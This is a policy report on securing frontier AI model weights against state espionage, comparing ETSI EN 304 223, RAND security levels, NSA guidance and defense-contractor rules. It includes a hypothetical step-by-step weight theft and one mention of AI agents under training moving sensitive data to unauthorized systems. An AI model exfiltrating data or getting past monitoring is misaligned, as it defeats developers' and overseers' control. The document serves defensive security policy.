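| Patching | Updates for the AI system "where possible" | Very frequent updates to the company's software, with checks that staff install them | Testing and signing before any new code runs in an enclave |
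| Logging | Compulsory logs; analysis only recommended | Continuous monitoring by people and software | Logs protected in hardware; checks for data hidden in ordinary traffic |
| Secrets in conversation | General security training | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement and training | Discussion only in approved places; no staff shared between the top compartments |
| Testing | Security tests before release; independent testers recommended | Continuous break-in tests, with an elite outside team that can see designs and code | Repeated attempts to steal the weights; a search for undiscovered software flaws |

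The patching row refers to security updates for AI systems, which ETSI requires developers to supply and operators to pass on to users. ETSI does not directly require a developer to update its employees' laptops, which an intruder is more likely to attack first. The committee probably assumed that companies already update them.

### A theft in stages

In a hypothetical case, a developer with 2,000 employees meets EN 304 223 and takes its requirements seriously. A foreign intelligence service assigns a team of 100 people to spend a year trying to steal the weights of the developer's newest model, which makes this an OC4 operation.

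The team starts with the cheapest method, sending employees convincing messages. ETSI EN 304 223 requires security training suited to each person's role, so most employees ignore the messages, but one contractor enters a password on a fake page. At SL2, staff log in with a hardware key, so the password alone would be useless. The ETSI standard does not require hardware keys, so the team gets in.

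The contractor's account is a poor starting point because the company has separated its development systems from the rest of the network and given each person only the permissions they need, as ETSI requires. To get further, the team uses an unpublished software flaw. According to RAND, attackers who use such a flaw risk exposing it, which could make it unusable in other operations. The baseline has not stopped the team, but it has made the team take that risk.

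Next the team looks for a forgotten copy of the weights. At many companies it might find one left over from an experiment and complete the theft within weeks. But this company keeps the inventory that ETSI requires and has deleted its stray copies. The remaining copies are on a few well-guarded servers that the team cannot reach from the research systems.

The team therefore tries to recruit an insider. An intelligence officer befriends an engineer who maintains those servers and has money troubles, and eventually offers to pay for a copy. Nothing in EN 304 223 is designed to prevent this. At SL3, the engineer would need a colleague's approval, and an insider threat program might detect a change in the engineer's behavior. At SL5, the company would also have interviewed the engineer before granting access, would require reports of contacts with foreigners, and would never leave the engineer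 alone with the machines.

The engineer copies the file in small pieces and sends them out over several weeks. The company's logs record the transfers, but nobody is required to read them. SL3 monitoring would have a fair chance of detecting the pattern. The kind of hardware limit required at SL4 would stretch the transfer over years, and at SL5 there would be no outside connection to use.

The engineer also explains over dinner how the company trained the model. Only the insight security levels address this, mainly by keeping people who maintain servers from learning the whole training recipe.

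When the company discovers the theft months later, the incident plan and logs required by ETSI help investigators work out what happened, but they cannot get the weights back.

In this story the baseline turned a few weeks of remote work into most of a year's effort and a risky recruitment. The engineer could have reported the approach, and the officer could have been arrested. A service with an easier target of similar value might have chosen that instead, but only a few companies have frontier models, so an intelligence service that wants one has few other targets.

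### Basic lapses help states too

The best argument for the baseline is that states exploit the same mistakes as other attackers. RAND scores four common lapses high for states, and some of them fairly high even for amateurs. The method in the last row depends much more on a state's resources.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
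| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting badly configured systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Real attacks fit this pattern. Operation Aurora, a campaign widely attributed to China, stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. According to RAND, the attackers got in through targeted phishing messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting algorithmic secrets requires "robust baseline security practices even before addressing more-sophisticated threats".

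This is convincing evidence that basic measures are useful against states, and probably necessary. A shielded building does little good if an intruder can log in with a password that someone posted online by mistake. Basic measures also spare the security team constant minor intrusions, so it has more time to look for skilled intruders.

The argument supports ordinary good security more than it supports EN 304 223, though. The standard does not mention passwords, multi-factor authentication or encryption, all of which are in RAND's benchmark for SL1. It requires companies to identify "appropriate measures" for access control, which a company could do with a strong login system or a fairly weak one. A careful company would probably have good security even without the standard.

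Closing off the easy methods may also make a criminal gang give up, but a state can move on to using zero-days, compromising a supplier or recruiting an employee. AI agents are making purely digital attacks easier for everyone, so more attackers are likely to find basic lapses, and to find them sooner.

The baseline may do more good at other companies than at the frontier developers. A developer's weights can leak through its suppliers and customers, as Mistral's apparently did. Few of those companies will ever build to SL4 or SL5, but all of them could meet a baseline. ETSI requires a developer to investigate any outside provider it works with, and recommends making sure the provider follows EN 304 223. A frontier developer could require compliance in its contracts, but it would still need stricter terms for any supplier that handles its weights.

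### What "proportionate" could require

Defenders of EN 304 223 can also argue that it already requires more of a frontier developer than of a shop with a chatbot. A developer must analyze the threats to its systems, manage the risks, and give its weights "proportionate protections". After so many public warnings, a frontier developer could hardly leave foreign intelligence services out of an honest analysis. If the weights cost billions of dollars to produce and a government might spend $10 million to steal them, encryption and locked doors are not proportionate. On this reading, a frontier developer that stops at SL2 does not conform to the standard.

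One provision seems to go even further, requiring developers to protect "sensitive data, such as training or test data" against unauthorized access without mentioning proportion. Taken literally, it would require them to stop every attacker, which no company can promise. But the provision on confidential training data and weights, shortly afterwards, requires only proportionate protection, so it presumably softens the general duty.

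The demanding reading is reasonable, and a conscientious security chief could use it to ask for a larger budget, but nothing obliges a less conscientious company to accept it. RAND warns that organizations that set their own security requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust protection takes. It considers this acceptable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach would also harm society.

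If a regulator or customer named a security level, that level would determine how well the developer protected its weights, and EN 304 223 would supply only the legal or contractual basis for requiring it. That could still be valuable, because interpreting an existing standard is easier than agreeing on a new one. RAND also warns that a long fixed list can draw a company's attention away from its own weaknesses. The named level would work best as a minimum, with the company still required to analyze its own systems.

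### Ordinary controls at the higher levels

The higher levels of protection depend on ordinary controls. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs "most controls from existing high-security baselines" as well as the measures in their draft. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built security foundations are important. RAND generally advises developers to get the measures at one level working well before spending money on the next.

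Money spent on a baseline is rarely wasted, and a developer that neglects the baseline will not reach SL5. But RAND says companies that need to move up several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures, such as those involving buildings and chips, before they finish the baseline.

Some ordinary practices also have to change at the highest security levels. Companies usually want to install updates as quickly as possible, but in a weight enclave new code has to be tested and signed first. ETSI recommends that operators always be able to restore a system to a known good state, but RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any alternative way to retrieve lost encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. A developer at that level therefore accepts some risk of losing access to its own weights.

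### What a certificate is taken to mean

Criticizing a baseline for failing to stop spies may seem unfair, since nobody promised that it would. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" after organizations apply their controls. A standard for hospitals, shops and software companies can succeed even if a leading intelligence service could defeat it.

This is a good defense of the committees, but the people who rely on a certificate often have not read the standard. A board member may hear that the company conforms to the European Standard for AI security and conclude that the problem is solved, and a customer may stop asking questions. The security team may collect evidence for assessors when it should be looking for intruders.

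Outsiders such as investors and legislators are probably more likely than frontier developers to mistake a certificate for protection against a state. Developers employ specialists who know the difference, while outsiders have less information. A legislature that believes an existing standard already covers the theft of frontier models may see no reason to consider anything stronger, so the certificate could do harm even if every measure behind it is useful.

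A certificate would be less misleading if it named the class of attacker the assessors had in mind. Readers can't tell from "conforms to EN 304 223" who could still break in, but they could at least tell from "tested against OC3 operations" that the tests did not cover a state's full effort. Certifying this way would require assessors who can imitate such attackers and a fixed test for each level. RAND's benchmarks do not provide those tests.

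An SL5 certificate could mislead people too. RAND defines the level cautiously, but a buyer or minister might easily take the highest number on the scale for a guarantee.

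## Public and classified guidance from intelligence agencies

To imitate a state's attack, assessors need to know how states attack. Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the American NSA and the British GCHQ, have much of that knowledge because they intercept foreign communications and usually also protect their own government's secret systems. GCHQ gives public advice through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the US government has intelligence and long cybersecurity experience that would help AI companies protect their systems.

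The agencies may know less than the companies hope. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Still, an agency that routinely breaks into foreign networks knows which defenses are hard to get past, and one that reads foreign spies' messages may learn which companies they are targeting.

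### Public advice since 2023

In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies from 18 countries, including the NSA, endorsed it. The guidelines are for providers of AI systems, both companies that train models and companies that build products on someone else's. They mention that an attacker can copy a model by obtaining its weights or by querying it. To protect against this, they recommend standard cybersecurity practices and controls on the query interface.

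The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published with American and allied partners in April 2024, gives more specific advice on weights. It recommends hardening the interfaces for accessing them, disabling unneeded hardware connections, and protecting against leaks through electromagnetic emissions. It also recommends storing the weights in a separate, highly restricted enclave or a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device. Such modules normally hold encryption keys and are far too small for terabytes of weights, so a frontier developer would have to keep the key in the module and protect the encrypted weights separately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a tamper-proof module for the weights themselves among the ten most important projects in the field.

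This advice resembles parts of SL3 and SL4, but the NSA wrote it mainly for organizations that run someone else's AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. These organizations have a finished model and little reason to let people experiment on its weights. The difficult choices about access arise at frontier developers, where hundreds of researchers work on unfinished models.

Later guidance addresses other subjects. A May 2025 sheet on data security covers the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, in which real-world data gradually diverges from the training data. It recommends tracking where data came from and signing it cryptographically, so it is more useful against sabotage than against theft. The NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* list also includes December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as power plants.

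In April 2026 the NSA joined the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies in publishing advice on AI agents. The NSA recommended it to organizations that use agents, including defense companies (NSA, 2026). The advice is about using agents safely in general, especially in critical infrastructure, and covers agents with too many privileges, insecure components from suppliers and unclear accountability.

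Two documents from the autumn of 2026 relate more closely to a frontier developer's own work. In October the agencies published practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under training or evaluation act outside their users' intent, for example by moving sensitive data to unauthorized systems (NSA, 2026). These incidents originate with the developer's own model, though some of the same monitoring might also catch a human thief.

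The other is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote for US AI companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

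The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, share information with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers would make the copied data less valuable, but a developer that suspects the wrong customer would give a paying user worse answers. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, but they do not allege that it directed the campaigns. The advisory does not cover theft of the weight files.

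None of these documents is a plan for stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a developer's unreleased model.

### What Congress asked the NSA to write

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defense act passed in December 2025, requires the NSA to develop guidance against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help a foreign state most, and strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, and it must also consider sabotage.

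The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a separate bill from June 2025, would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". It had not become law by January 2026.

| Subject | Section 6601 | Playbook bill |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Nation-state adversaries | States and other attackers with large resources |
| What to protect | Advanced AI technologies and their supply chain | AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security, including weights and "core algorithmic insights" |
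| Insiders | No mention; the focus is on cybersecurity | Theft by insiders counts; staff vetting and security clearances are among the topics |
| Contact with developers | Optional | Compulsory, including interviews and visits to facilities |
| Form | Classified or unclassified | A public version, with an optional classified annex |
| Deadline | None | A first report after 90 days and a final one after 270 |
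| Government's own role | No mention | Which levels of security would need substantial government involvement |

The last row probably shows the most important difference. RAND thought that SL5 would require help from the national security community, and the bill would require the NSA to specify what help is needed and at what point it becomes necessary. The NSA would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The bill would require it to work with a federally funded research center that has studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND.

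Section 6601 gives the NSA's director much more freedom. The director has to publish the guidance, but may do so at a classified level and decides which companies should receive it. A document that only a handful of cleared people see could therefore satisfy the law. The guidance would have been due on September 14, 2026 under the bill's final deadline. Because there is no deadline, an outsider can't easily tell whether the NSA is late, has finished in secret, or has barely started.

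### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. It also aims to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Three of its sections are relevant to theft, and each set a 120-day deadline, which fell on October 3.

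Section 4(c), the part of the memorandum for developers, directs the defense and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers play the attacker, help with vetting staff, security research that companies cannot do alone, and better protection for data centers. Help with vetting would address a weakness that Thiergart and colleagues found in their own SL5 draft. All of these measures are optional, so an agency could form a partnership that includes none of them.

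Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy and guidance on "baseline AI security practices" for the national security enterprise, meaning the defense department, the intelligence agencies and others with a security role. This separate baseline is addressed to the government, but it could affect developers that supply those agencies if officials copy its practices into contracts.

Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of testing and verifying AI systems, including ways to check that high-security systems meet requirements and continue to meet them. Such methods could supply the tests that RAND's benchmarks lack. However, the memorandum allows the agencies to write them "at appropriate classification levels", so commercial auditors might never see the most useful ones.

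No public document that clearly responds to any of the three sections seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because Section 4(c) calls for partnerships, which produce no document, and the other two sections only require officials to submit drafts for review before publication. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

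There are signs of private activity. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that later that month the NSA's deputy director described the agency's key role in a new voluntary program for testing models but did not say which companies were taking part. The September advisory on distillation also fits section 4(c), which names distillation, though the agencies may have been working on it already.

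By October the NSA had changed the name of the office responsible for much of this work from the Artificial Intelligence Security Center to the Super Intelligence Security Center. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the center's work also covers ordinary AI. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* includes protection from theft in its definition of security, but the center's stated mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. A frontier developer with no defense business falls only marginally within that mission.

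### Why public texts leave things out

Agencies hold back partly because a public warning can make them lose the source behind it. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service can defeat an encryption device, and a frontier developer uses that device on the line between two sites. A public warning would let the developer replace the device, but it would also reveal to the foreign service that someone is reading its messages, and the NSA might learn nothing more from them.

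The NSA may also want to use the flaw itself, which would give it a reason not to warn developers who rely on it for warnings. The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for their own operations. A Senate bill would have the NSA's director evaluate how well the process identifies AI vulnerabilities, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

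But agencies publish more about attackers than this suggests. The distillation advisory names companies, the models they copied and the techniques they used. In October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and others issued an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on methods to steal sensitive data (NSA, 2026). Agencies presumably keep secret their newest knowledge and anything that would identify a source. Public advisories probably cover a good deal of what OC4 operations do, since these often use common methods. Classified information matters more against OC5 attackers, whose capabilities RAND's experts could not agree on.

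Some technical standards are also restricted. Much of the material on TEMPEST protection against electromagnetic spying is classified, and the versions released under freedom of information law have many key values blacked out. A developer can build a shielded room to the 100-decibel figure in the SL5 draft, but it can't compare its equipment's emissions with the limits the government sets for its own equipment. The problem is narrow, because the ICD 705 construction rules and the "Rule of Two" for encryption devices are public, so a company can copy much of the architecture of a classified network without seeing anything secret.

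It is less clear how much the need for agreement weakens the public texts. Six agencies from five countries signed the April 2026 advice on agents, and far more endorsed the 2023 guidelines. An agency that wants to include a sensitive detail would need all its partners to agree, and some may not have clearance to see the evidence. The distillation advisory, which came from three agencies of one government, is much more specific. However, it describes a particular campaign, while the other two give general advice to a very wide audience. As with the ETSI standard, they may be less specific more because of the breadth of their audience than because of the number of signatories.

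Public advice is incomplete mainly because agencies can't reveal what they know about particular attackers. They have much less excuse for not advising frontier developers on how to organize access to model weights. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already published detailed proposals on that without classified appendices, and the NSA could publicly endorse, correct or add to them.

### Objections to relying on secret advice

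Engineers have long objected to secrecy in security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A well-designed enclave for model weights should likewise withstand an attacker who has read the plans, and a developer can plan for the worst case without knowing which government has which tool.

Kerckhoffs's principle is right about what a defense should withstand, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to build first, because it doesn't address which attacks are most likely. An agency that knows how often foreign services use emissions or hidden microphones could tell a developer whether to spend its next $100 million on shielding or on staff vetting.

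Classified advice is also awkward to use. Most of the people who configure a developer's servers have no security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information after a background investigation. Frontier developers recruit all over the world, and foreign citizens generally can't get a clearance. The company also can't put a classified document on its ordinary network or discuss it in an ordinary meeting, so the few employees who can read the advice can't easily use it to change how their colleagues handle the weights.

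Outsiders also can't check classified guidance for mistakes. In their public advisory on distillation, the agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied in that period includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. Anyone can spot this mistake because the advisory is public, but a similar one in a classified document might last for years and could lead a developer to guard the wrong thing.

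Secrecy also makes it hard to hold the government to account. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this is "like a secret regulatory regime". A company that gets favorable treatment has no reason to complain, and its competitors may never find out.

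### Sharing without publishing

An agency can privately share part of what it knows. With the faulty encryption device, an official could tell the developer's security chief to replace it within a month, without explaining how the NSA knows about the fault. The foreign service might notice the change, but companies replace equipment for many reasons. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would set up a three-year pilot program, run by the NSA's center, to share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers.

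Classified briefings work better when a few people at the company have clearances. They can ask questions, judge how serious the threat is, and turn the briefing into instructions that uncleared engineers can follow. But the cleared staff can't tell their colleagues the reasons for those instructions. A company can easily replace one device on trust, but if the classified advice is to reject a whole delivery of AI chips, the chief executive will want to know why, so some senior managers would need clearances too.

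In joint testing, government experts attack the developer's systems and report what they reached. An engineer can then fix an open route without seeing the underlying intelligence or knowing which foreign service uses it. The testing also gives the company some assurance, which a briefing does not. The NSA's voluntary program appears to concentrate on testing what a model can do rather than whether someone could steal it. The Senate bill would also have the NSA's center offer a test bed for outside research on AI security.

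Close cooperation also creates a risk, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit government testers who have access to the weights. The NSA has lost secrets before, including hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Developers can reduce this risk by having the testers try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the real weights.

The encryption scare of 2026 shows how private exchanges can produce public advice. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The matter stayed secret for months before the NSA issued a public warning with specific instructions for companies.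 VandeHei considered this good governance. It was an unusually easy case, since the companies wanted the warning published and the remedy, newer encryption, was already available.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank priorities. The experts ranked the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness, but three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing to AI developers. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers considered it when checking the recommendations. The ranking for threat sharing is easier to trust, because Irregular would gain less from it.

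All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A company can decline a briefing, or attend one and decide that the remedy costs too much. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The defense department already has more leverage over its own suppliers, and Section 1513 of the same defense act would extend that approach to the AI the department buys.

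## Defense contractor rules as a model for AI developers

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys goods and services from about 200,000 private companies. Foreign intelligence services have tried to steal from those companies for decades, so the department writes security requirements into its contracts. One set of rules covers classified information, and another covers sensitive but unclassified information. Large contractors often have to follow both.

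### Rules for classified work

The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), a federal regulation since 2021, sets the rules for classified information held by private companies. A company first needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision to trust the company as a whole with classified information. To apply, it needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that the work requires classified access. A frontier developer therefore can't get a clearance simply because it wants better security.

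Every employee who handles classified information needs a personal clearance, as do the company's top manager and the officials in charge of security and insider threats. Government investigators can use records that private employers can't see, so the private vetting in the SL5 draft can't include those records. Only US citizens qualify for a clearance, though the government can give a foreign citizen with a rare skill limited access to information below top secret.

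The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign investor has a small stake, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. An investor that controls the company may have to hand nearly all its authority to cleared Americans. Sovereign funds from the Gulf states and Singapore have bought minority stakes in frontier developers, which would probably call for the milder measures.

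The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects cleared companies and can suspend a company's clearance, which stops its classified work. Since 2016 the rules have also required an insider threat program that includes staff training and monitoring of classified networks. These rules probably come closer to SL5 than any other security rules the US government applies to private companies.

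### Rules for unclassified work

Most defense suppliers never see a classified document, but they may hold drawings or test results that a foreign military would want. The government calls this material controlled unclassified information (CUI). A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's purchasing rules, requires contractors to protect CUI and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI had no such duty when a hacker got into its employee forum in 2023, and it did not tell the FBI.

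Contractors protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) by following NIST's SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements. These include several measures missing from EN 304 223, such as multi-factor authentication, staff screening and physical security. But NIST derived most of the list from its moderate baseline, so the list is not designed for an attacker with the resources of a state.

NIST's SP 800-172 adds 35 requirements to protect against advanced persistent threats. The Defense Department chose 24 of them for its most sensitive unclassified contracts. These include a security center that operates around the clock, yearly penetration tests and active searches for hidden intruders. The department left out the other 11, including two-person approval for critical operations, which RAND recommends from SL3 upward.

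The department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check that contractors meet these requirements. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes the program's three levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Federal contract information, in the first row of the table, is routine unpublished information about a contract.

| CMMC level | Information | Requirements | Who was to assess | Since July 2026 |
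|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | The company, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 | An accredited outside firm if the CUI is defense-related, otherwise the company, every three years | The company only |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Defense Department assessors, every three years | Suspended |

### What a false claim costs

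A senior official at each company has to affirm every year that it meets the requirements. Under the False Claims Act, a false affirmation can cost the company three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough to make the company liable, even without a deliberate lie. Employees who report the fraud can share in the money recovered. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) cites recent settlements of $4.6 million and $875,000.

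The larger settlement involved the contractor MORSECORP. Companies score themselves by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they don't meet. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021, according to the Justice Department. A consultant later calculated the score as −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

A settlement of that size would be small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.5 million an hour. But damages grow with the size of the contract. If a false score tainted an entire $200 million contract, tripled damages would come to $600 million. The executive who signs also has a personal reason to ask whether the score is right. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts that AI suppliers will become prime targets for such cases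 once the Pentagon has security rules for them.

### The phase-in of CMMC

Congress ordered a framework like CMMC in December 2019. After complaints about its cost and complexity, the department simplified the program, and the first requirements entered contracts on November 10, 2025. This first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. Many contracts were due to require outside assessments a year later.

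On July 13, 2026, the department suspended that second phase and everything after it. It called the program "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defense industry quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the industry. By the department's estimates, a small company would spend $148,200 in the first year to meet SP 800-171, and an outside assessment would cost about $105,000 more.

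There were also too few assessors. More than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, and GAO counted 92 firms authorized to conduct them in December 2025. Because each certificate lasts three years, every firm would have had to complete about one assessment a day.

A task force had 60 days to review the program. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry by September 9 and was still reading them. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal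 News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Department of War does not seem to have restored outside assessments by early December 2026. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report incidents and sign affirmations, and the government still assesses selected companies itself. Fuentes and colleagues think the department can still demand an outside assessment in individual contracts, but the department says on its CMMC page that the program may now require only self-assessments.

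Davies argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment records only the state of a network on one day. That criticism would apply even more to a frontier developer, whose systems could change completely within the three years a certificate lasts. But self-assessments have the same limitation, and they are done by the company with the most to gain from a high score.

Contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). Outside assessors had also been finding export-control breaches that the contractors did not know about, according to industry reports cited by Fuentes and colleagues. Arrington, who once held Davies' job, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

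The reasons for the suspension mostly do not apply to frontier developers. A company that spends billions on computing can afford a $105,000 assessment, and the government's own assessors could presumably examine a handful of developers without using private firms. The suspension may suggest that a program covering 100,000 companies is vulnerable to complaints from the smallest ones, and that a separate regime for frontier developers would be safer from such complaints.

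### What Section 1513 requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to build on existing programs, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The department must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors to follow the framework.

Besides government data, the section covers any AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" in its development and deployment, including source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods used to develop the system. A contractor would therefore have to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The requirement applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department, which could include a cloud provider.

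Under EN 304 223, a developer has to guess what its protections should be proportionate to. Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of theft or tampering, so a developer could no longer treat theft as a purely commercial loss. The department must also prioritize the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most.

The strictest requirements for those systems must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". US law defines national security systems by their use, such as intelligence, command of military forces or the handling of classified information. Some hold top secret material on isolated networks, and others are unclassified. The requirements could therefore call for roughly SL5-level security or for something much weaker, depending on which national security systems officials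 compare against.

Other parts of the section pull toward weaker or more general rules:

- The department must weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits.
- Requirements must be narrowly tailored to each contractor's work, as far as practicable.
- The extra measures for the most capable systems should suit all the department's software where feasible, though some may be specific to AI.
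- The passage on insider threats mentions only the department's own workforce, although the framework has to cover all relevant aspects of security.

It makes sense for officials to consider how much security rules slow research, since the government also cares whether a developer falls behind a foreign rival. But officials can see the delays every week, while they can't easily see the thefts that the rules prevent. They may therefore underestimate the benefit of the rules, especially in a department that has just suspended CMMC for slowing its purchases.

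Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on gaps by August 31. Neither the Section 1513 framework nor a contract clause based on it seems to have been public by early December 2026. The department may have sent its update and report to the congressional committees without publishing them.

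CMMC took almost six years to go from an act of Congress to the first contracts. At that pace, the AI requirements would arrive in late 2031, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force hopes to have its standard ready. Officials could move faster by reusing existing rules, but the program they are supposed to extend is under review.

### How well the rules have worked

The department created CMMC because its contractors were not following the rules they had already accepted. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies did not consistently protect CUI as their contracts required. The failings included missing multi-factor authentication and weak passwords, basic lapses that both amateurs and states can exploit. The department had mostly relied on contractors' promises to meet the requirements instead of checking whether they did.

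Foreign states have kept stealing from contractors. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes early that year from a company doing undersea warfare research for the US Navy. The stolen data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor kept the material on an unclassified network, although it was highly sensitive when combined. The theft came only weeks after the deadline for meeting SP 800-171. It involved more data than a trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes.

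The rules for classified work have failed too, mostly through insiders. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of secret NSA files in 2013, worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. So did Harold Martin, who took classified material home for about two decades before the FBI found it in 2016. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data, enough to hold 25 copies of a 2-terabyte model, though not all of it was classified. Both men had top secret clearances, so even government vetting does not remove the need for two-person rules and searches at the door.

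These cases don't show how many thefts the rules prevented. The inspector general's findings suggest that the unclassified rules have never been properly tested, because many companies did not follow them. A network that met all 110 requirements would be harder to steal from, but it would still lack most of what RAND considers necessary against an OC4 operation. The classified rules are much stronger. A foreign service that wants secrets from a cleared company often has to recruit an insider, and nobody outside the government can say how often it succeeds.

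GAO also reports that the NSA gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and looks for weaknesses in their networks. Only about 1,600 companies, less than 1 percent of the industry, were taking part in August 2025. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum offers similar support to willing AI developers, so a developer might get this help without accepting a contractor's duties.

### Applying the rules to a commercial model

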